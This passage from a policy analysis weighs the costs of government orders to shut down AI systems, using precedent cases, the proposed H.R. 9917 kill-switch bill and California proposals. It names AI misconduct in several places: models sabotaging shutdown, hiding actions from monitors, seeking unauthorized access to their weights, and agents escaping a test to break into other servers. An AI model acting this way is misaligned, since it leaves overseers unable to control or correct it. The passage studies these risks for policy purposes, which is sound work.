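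PG&E then installed switches that divide its network into smaller sections, and more weather stations to show which sections are in danger. It cut power to about two million customers in 2019 (counting some more than once), about 650,000 in 2020 and about 80,000 in 2021. Milder weather probably accounts for some of the decline, but practice, public anger and better equipment also appear to have made the shutoffs more targeted.

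### Keeping Waymo off the freeway

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, restricting an AI system that people were already using. Several of the cars had entered a freeway construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the state's ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

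The state could act on such limited evidence partly because a narrow restriction was available. A week later, Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Passengers lost a faster route, and some probably chose a human driver instead. This was also Waymo's second pause in freeway service that year, so it had some practice operating without freeways.

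A restriction like this can reduce safety as well as cost money. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The overall figure can't establish whether that advantage holds on freeways, but if it does, passengers who switch to human drivers are at greater risk. Officials would face the same problem on a larger scale if they shut down AI that defends hospitals from hackers.

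Officials could restrict the cars easily because they knew where each one was and which company was responsible for it. The cars also do not hide from regulators or copy themselves into someone else's vehicle. The case is therefore good evidence that officials will use a cheap, targeted measure when they have one, but we can infer little from it about what they would do without one.

### The five cases side by side

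| Case | Time to decision | Evidence at the time | Cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | 56 minutes after the first crash | Three deliberate crashes | Roughly $700 million in airline revenue | Federal airport screening |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash, 4½ months after the first | Two similar crashes and satellite data | Over $18 billion for Boeing, from the worldwide grounding | Stricter certification, and a next-day grounding in 2024 |
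| California power cuts, 2019 | Several days of forecasts | Dangerous weather, but no fire yet | Up to $2.5 billion for one cut | Smaller, better-aimed cuts |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | At most 3 days after release | One disputed report of a bypass | No published figure | More government testing before release |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Soon after several incidents | Cars in a closed construction zone | Freeway rides, while city service continued | A nationwide pause in driverless freeway rides |

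Cost did not prevent any of these decisions, and it is a serious explanation for a delay only in the case of the 737 MAX. It seems to have had more influence on how long a measure lasted and how much it covered. Officials reopened the airspace after two days and settled with Anthropic in under three weeks, and PG&E later cut power to fewer people. The 737 MAX stayed grounded much longer, but passengers could fly on other planes.

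People may find it easier to order a stop when they expect to end it soon. Airlines could search a plane before it took off, and PG&E could inspect a line before switching it back on. Officials have no similar way to check whether copies of a rogue model remain, so they may find it harder to order a shutdown aimed at one.

Two of the decisions concerned a danger that was likely enough to worry about but not yet visible. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the plane keep flying even though it expected more crashes, while PG&E cut the power because it expected fires. Grounding the plane would have imposed a large, certain loss on a major manufacturer and its airline customers, whereas PG&E was protecting itself from liability at its customers' expense. A governor deciding whether to order a shutdown over a suspected rogue model seems closer to the FAA's position, because the state wouldn't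 have to pay for the model's damage and businesses would blame the governor for the shutdown.

All five cases are American, and all five are well known because somebody eventually stopped something. Relying on such cases makes officials look more decisive than they are. Suppose officials receive 100 serious warnings and act on 10, and all 10 stoppages make the news. Of the 90 warnings they ignore, 88 come to nothing and nobody hears of them, while 2 end in disaster and become famous. Someone who studied the 12 famous cases would conclude that officials act on 83% of serious warnings, when the true figure is 10%.

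Famous delays are also disproportionately ones that ended badly, so they can make waiting seem more foolish than it usually is. People study the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying after its first crash because a second crash followed. If Boeing had fixed the software in time, the same decision would look like sensible restraint to anyone who remembered it.

A fairer study would start from warnings instead of stoppages. The FAA estimates the risk from other aircraft defects, so a researcher could check how often it grounded planes at each level of estimated risk, and whether it required stronger evidence when more planes would be affected. Utilities' records of canceled power cuts would let the researcher compare forecasts that led to a blackout with equally bad forecasts that did not. If officials and utilities were less likely to act on equally strong warnings when stopping was expected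 to cause larger losses, that would be much better evidence that cost deters them than any single decision.

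## Laws and preparations that change the cost of an order

The Commerce Department probably relied on export rules not written for AI models when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would create a power designed for this purpose and require companies to prepare for such orders. California's governor wants similar powers for the state. Laws like these can reduce the cost of a shutdown by allowing narrower orders, but much of the cost depends on what hospitals, businesses and data center operators have ready when an order arrives.

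### What H.R. 9917 would allow

The bill covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to take such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text Lieu published lists four kinds:

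- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

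Only the second kind requires any harm, so the Secretary could act early. The Secretary would still have to conclude that one of these events had happened, which someone with a 10% suspicion can't honestly do. But a listed event can be easier to establish than a model's plans. Investigators may be certain that a model disabled a log even if they can't tell whether it is planning an attack.

The list also has gaps. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and an opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that this leaves out the incidents that prompted the bill. The Hugging Face breach did begin in a test, though a lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's servers. The gap is clearer for the June order. Amazon's researchers had only found a way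 around a model's safeguards, which isn't a covered incident unless it leads to one of the four events, yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a statement from Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to that episode too.

The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill on July 23, 2026, but it has not become law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three live California and federal proposals on November 23, none of them enacted. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

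### Where the bill deals with disruption

| Provision | When it applies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated measures: throttling, disabling a capability, suspension, shutdown | When the Secretary writes the rules for companies | The Secretary must consider requiring them |
| Moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier model | Same | Same |
| Risk of disrupting critical infrastructure | Same | The Secretary must consider it |
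| Proportionality | When the Secretary gives an order | The action must fit the nature and immediacy of the incident |
| Notice to operators and users | After the order | The company must tell them how the order may affect them, as far as practicable |
| Appeal | After the order | The order stays in force in the meantime |

The provisions that would most help a hospital apply to the rules, which the Secretary would have to issue within 90 days and update every year, but the emergency clause doesn't repeat them. An emergency order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the clause doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the incident against canceled operations or stalled benefit payments. If the rules hadn't already required companies to prepare a backup, companies couldn't create one overnight in response to an order.

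A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A mistaken order could last a week before the agency had to respond. If it covered all of Anthropic's models, that week would cost the company up to $1.3 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. There is a good reason to keep the order in force, because a rogue model could spread during that time. But a hospital that lost the model could not appeal, because only the company would have that right. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

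The fine for defying an order is at most $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter, so a company whose main product was at stake might prefer to pay. The government could also sue, and a court order would be much harder to ignore.

Despite its name, H.R. 9917 authorizes only targeted measures. It lets the Secretary give orders to one company about its own AI, but not close a data center or stop inference generally. It would do little about the agent on leased computers in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. The mid-sized firm running that agent probably earns too little for the bill to cover it, and so does the colocation operator, which sells space and not AI. The original developer may be large enough, but it has no control over the agent. The Secretary could issue a rule widening the bill's definitions to close this gap.

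### California changes its mind

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to undergo yearly independent audits and to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of every such model they controlled. When shutting down a model, a developer would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' machines, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a very large model. Unlike H.R. 9917, the bill would therefore have covered some companies that only rent out computers.

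Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. R Street Institute's *California’s AI contradiction* quotes his objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" regardless of how people used a model. California's next attempt, SB 53, required less. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a draft of SB 53 made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model but did not require them to be able to.

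The rogue agents of 2026 revived the idea of an AI kill switch. On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to require one, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days.

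These proposals are not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority." The details of the law will matter a great deal to customers. A power to act when a company refuses is most useful while the company can still control the model, which is also when a shutdown costs least.

The British government rejected a proposal for an explicit power to shut down data centers. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, contains a more general power for ministers to direct the operators of essential services, including large data centers, when national security requires it and the direction is proportionate. This power might cover a shutdown. But operators are less likely to rehearse a shutdown if no law mentions it, and lawyers would have to settle during the emergency whether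 ministers could order one.

### Does weighing disruption slow an order?

Requiring officials to consider disruption before they order a shutdown could give every affected business an argument for delay. It could also make officials more willing to act, because they could show a court and the public that they had spared emergency call centers.

The effect depends on when officials do the weighing. In the $10 trillion example, a day's delay that reduces the share of harm averted from 0.5 to 0.45 costs an expected $50 billion, or about $2 billion an hour. If officials already have a list of services to spare, and an hour spent checking it cuts the cost of the shutdown from $100 billion to $80 billion, they save $20 billion for about $2 billion of delay. If they need two days to compile the list first, the delay costs $100 billion to save $20 billion.

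Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary would consider critical infrastructure while writing the rules, which is a sensible time to do it. SB 1047 left this to the developer during the emergency, though the developer may know little about which hospitals depend on the model. The best arrangement would probably combine advance rules with a short check at the time of the order, and let officials proceed if the check isn't finished within an hour.

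### The missing power to act fast

Colgan and colleagues found that no federal or state official could lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity quickly enough today, and power over developers doesn't solve that problem. Even a lawful order might fail, since backup power kept data centers running when the grid connection failed in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

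The white paper gives four reasons why officials might have to consider cutting the power: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI system has compromised the developer's controls, or nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. H.R. 9917 would help with an unwilling developer, and its list of incidents might shorten the argument about whether control has been lost. It would not help if the developer can't stop the model or can no longer trust its controls.

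Letting officials act faster against data centers might reduce the economic cost of an order. If they could make a colocation operator disconnect one customer's machines within an hour, they would have less reason to close the whole building later. A statute could allow that narrow order on modest evidence and require a judge's approval for any order that affects other tenants.

### Objections to the switch itself

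H.R. 9917 answers two of the questions that Klaassen and Frazier raise about kill switches by giving the power to the Secretary and limiting each order to one company's AI. The bill is less clear about when an order would be justified. A model that hides a trivial shortcut from a monitor may have "concealed an action," so the Secretary could treat behavior that engineers see every week as a covered incident. The proportionality rule would then have to prevent an excessive response.

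CyberScoop's opinion piece objects instead that a mandatory switch is a deliberate weakness. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let outsiders exploit that access. The piece argues that as AI agents spread into banking, power grids and water systems, a switch for the agents becomes a point of failure for all of these sectors.

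H.R. 9917 would leave the shutdown switch with the company and give the government only the right to order its use, which weakens the comparison. Companies already have such switches. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, and an intruder who seized the same controls could have done so without any new law. The risk would grow if the rules required a switch that one employee could use instantly. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown, but only one to throttle a model, would address much of that added risk.

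A hostile government could get American officials to shut down a widely used model on the day of a cyberattack by planting evidence that the model was evading its monitors. Keeping a separate model in reserve for defenders would limit the damage.

The *Washington Examiner* dismissed the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), six days after the bill's introduction. After the Hugging Face breach, it is hard to call escaped agents science fiction, though nothing on the scale of a collapsed power grid has happened.

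Political abuse is a more serious worry. Transformer described the June order as a new instrument of state power that officials could use immediately and unilaterally. It also doubted how much the order could achieve, since Chinese companies released models with strong coding abilities for anyone to download around the same time. A commenter in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models* warned that concentrated authority can serve political or commercial ends, while authority spread among too many people is useless in an emergency. H.R. 9917 concentrates authority and relies on an audit, a report to Congress and a court to check its use afterward. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, and nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information laws.

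The bill's supporters reply that having no law is worse. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process," and his office calls the use of export law in June awkward. This is a fair point, because the lack of such a law didn't prevent the June order but left it without a published trigger or a quick appeal.

The two sides also disagree about trade. CyberScoop's piece questions whether any foreign government would run American agents that Washington can have switched off. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares a shutdown switch to a car's brakes and expects developers who have one to win customers. Foreign customers are exposed either way because, as NEPIC explains, an American provider can connect to a data center in Britain and shut down a model hosted there. A law that clearly states when a shutdown can be ordered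 might reassure them a little, but it would also remind them of the risk.

### Six preparations and where people have tried them

| Preparation | Tried with AI | Tried elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallbacks | Anthropic's customers used its older models in June 2026 | South Korean immigration officers entered addresses by hand after the Daejeon fire |
| Lists of services to spare | No known case | Power companies, during planned blackouts |
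| Separation from essential systems | Some data centers house mainly AI chips, for commercial reasons | PG&E's smaller network sections |
| Drills | RAND's simulations, which tested decisions and not equipment | Netflix |
| Compensation | No known case | Airlines in 2001, poultry farmers |
| Agreed triggers | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Stock exchanges |

A fallback has to keep working under the order that stops the service it replaces. Another provider helps when officials stop one company's model, but not when they stop all of them. An earlier version of the same model may share the newer model's fault, and because it runs on the same kind of chips, it is no use if the data center closes. In a broad shutdown, a hospital can fall back only on a manual procedure or a small model on its own computers, and staff need to have practiced with it.

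The value of fallbacks depends on the threat. If they halved the cost of a one-week AI shutdown from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, the action threshold in the $10 trillion example would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, which would hardly affect anyone's decision. For a rogue agent that would do $20 billion of harm, half of which the shutdown would avert, the threshold would fall from 50% to 25%. Preparation matters most for mid-sized threats like this one. If such a shutdown came once in ten years, the fallbacks would save an average of $250 million a year in shutdown costs. They would also help in ordinary outages, which are much more frequent.

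A list of services to spare takes little effort to write, but it can easily contain mistakes. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power companies cut electricity to some natural gas facilities that had never registered as critical. Gas deliveries to power plants then fell, which made the power shortage worse. A list of essential AI services would also need to account for hidden dependencies, such as the login system that a hospital's exempt software uses. It would have to identify particular machines, because operators can't tell which cable to leave connected from general categories like those in RAND's simulation.

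Officials would need fewer exemptions if the systems for emergency calls and patient records ran in a different building from the AI chips, because they could close the AI building without interrupting those services. Moving existing systems would be expensive. A cheaper option is to keep both in one building with separate power and network connections, so that the operator can switch off only the AI chips. Engineers would also have to make sure that patient records still open when the AI model is off.

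Drills can find such problems before an emergency. Netflix runs software called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers during working hours, so its engineers have to build services that keep running when servers fail. AI companies could test their shutdown tools in similar drills. The automatic stop that failed at OpenAI in September might have failed harmlessly in a rehearsal first. California's plan to make developers demonstrate a shutdown would encourage such drills if the examiners are independent. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state may therefore assign auditors itself.

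Government compensation moves the cost of a shutdown from customers to taxpayers without reducing it. It could still make an order easier to give, because businesses that expect payment have less reason to demand exemptions or go to court. Businesses can't expect much compensation from providers whose terms exclude liability, as Anthropic's do, and H.R. 9917 doesn't provide for any.

A compensation fund for AI shutdowns could follow American policy on bird flu. The Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it orders destroyed, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. Since the end of 2024, some farms have also had to pass a biosecurity audit before they can receive another payment. Fully compensating everyone for an AI shutdown would remove the reason to prepare, so the fund could pay only customers who had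 tested a fallback, and start paying on the second day of a shutdown.

Triggers work best when they refer to something measurable. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, so nobody has to decide whether investors are panicking. This happened four times in March 2020. AI has no comparable number, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposed federal framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. Some events on H.R. 9917's list are still easy to check, such as unauthorized access to a model's weights, but a hidden intention is nearly impossible to prove. Good triggers would impose narrow measures automatically after checkable events and leave broad shutdowns to human judgment. Independent reviewers inside AI companies, which the Governor of California's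 *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) mentions, could confirm such events faster than officials who start with no information.

### Would officials use a cheaper shutdown too often?

Making shutdowns cheaper lowers the action threshold, so officials should order more of them. More will be false alarms, but the net benefit can still rise. Suppose that in the $10 trillion example, officials receive one alarm a year with a 5% chance of being right and twenty with a 0.5% chance each. If a shutdown costs $100 billion, the threshold is 2%, and they should act only on the first alarm. If preparation reduces the cost to $20 billion, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and they should act on all 21. The yearly cost of shutdowns rises from $100 billion to $420 billion, but the expected net benefit rises from $150 billion to $330 billion.

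This assumes that people obey the twenty-first order as promptly as the first. If repeated false alarms made them careless and halved the share of harm that each shutdown averts, the 21 orders would cost $45 billion more than the harm they prevented. Officials would then do better to reserve shutdowns for the stronger alarm and use targeted measures for other alarms.

Preparations can also make an order easier for officials without making it much cheaper for the public. Suppose a governor exempts the hospitals and large employers most likely to complain, and a federal fund pays everyone else. The governor may then feel only a fifth of the cost and order shutdowns at a fifth of the proper threshold. PG&E had a similar incentive when it cut off power to customers whose losses it didn't have to cover. An administration that dislikes an AI company might count the company's losses as a benefit.

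An expiry date would guard against both problems. A law could let officials order a shutdown for 72 hours on limited evidence, then require stronger evidence and a judge's approval to extend it. Officials could still act early on a suspicion, and businesses would know when a judge would next review the order. The deadline should force a decision rather than switch the model back on automatically, because otherwise a judge who needs another day could release a rogue model by being slow. The government should publish its evidence and the estimated losses as soon as it safely can.
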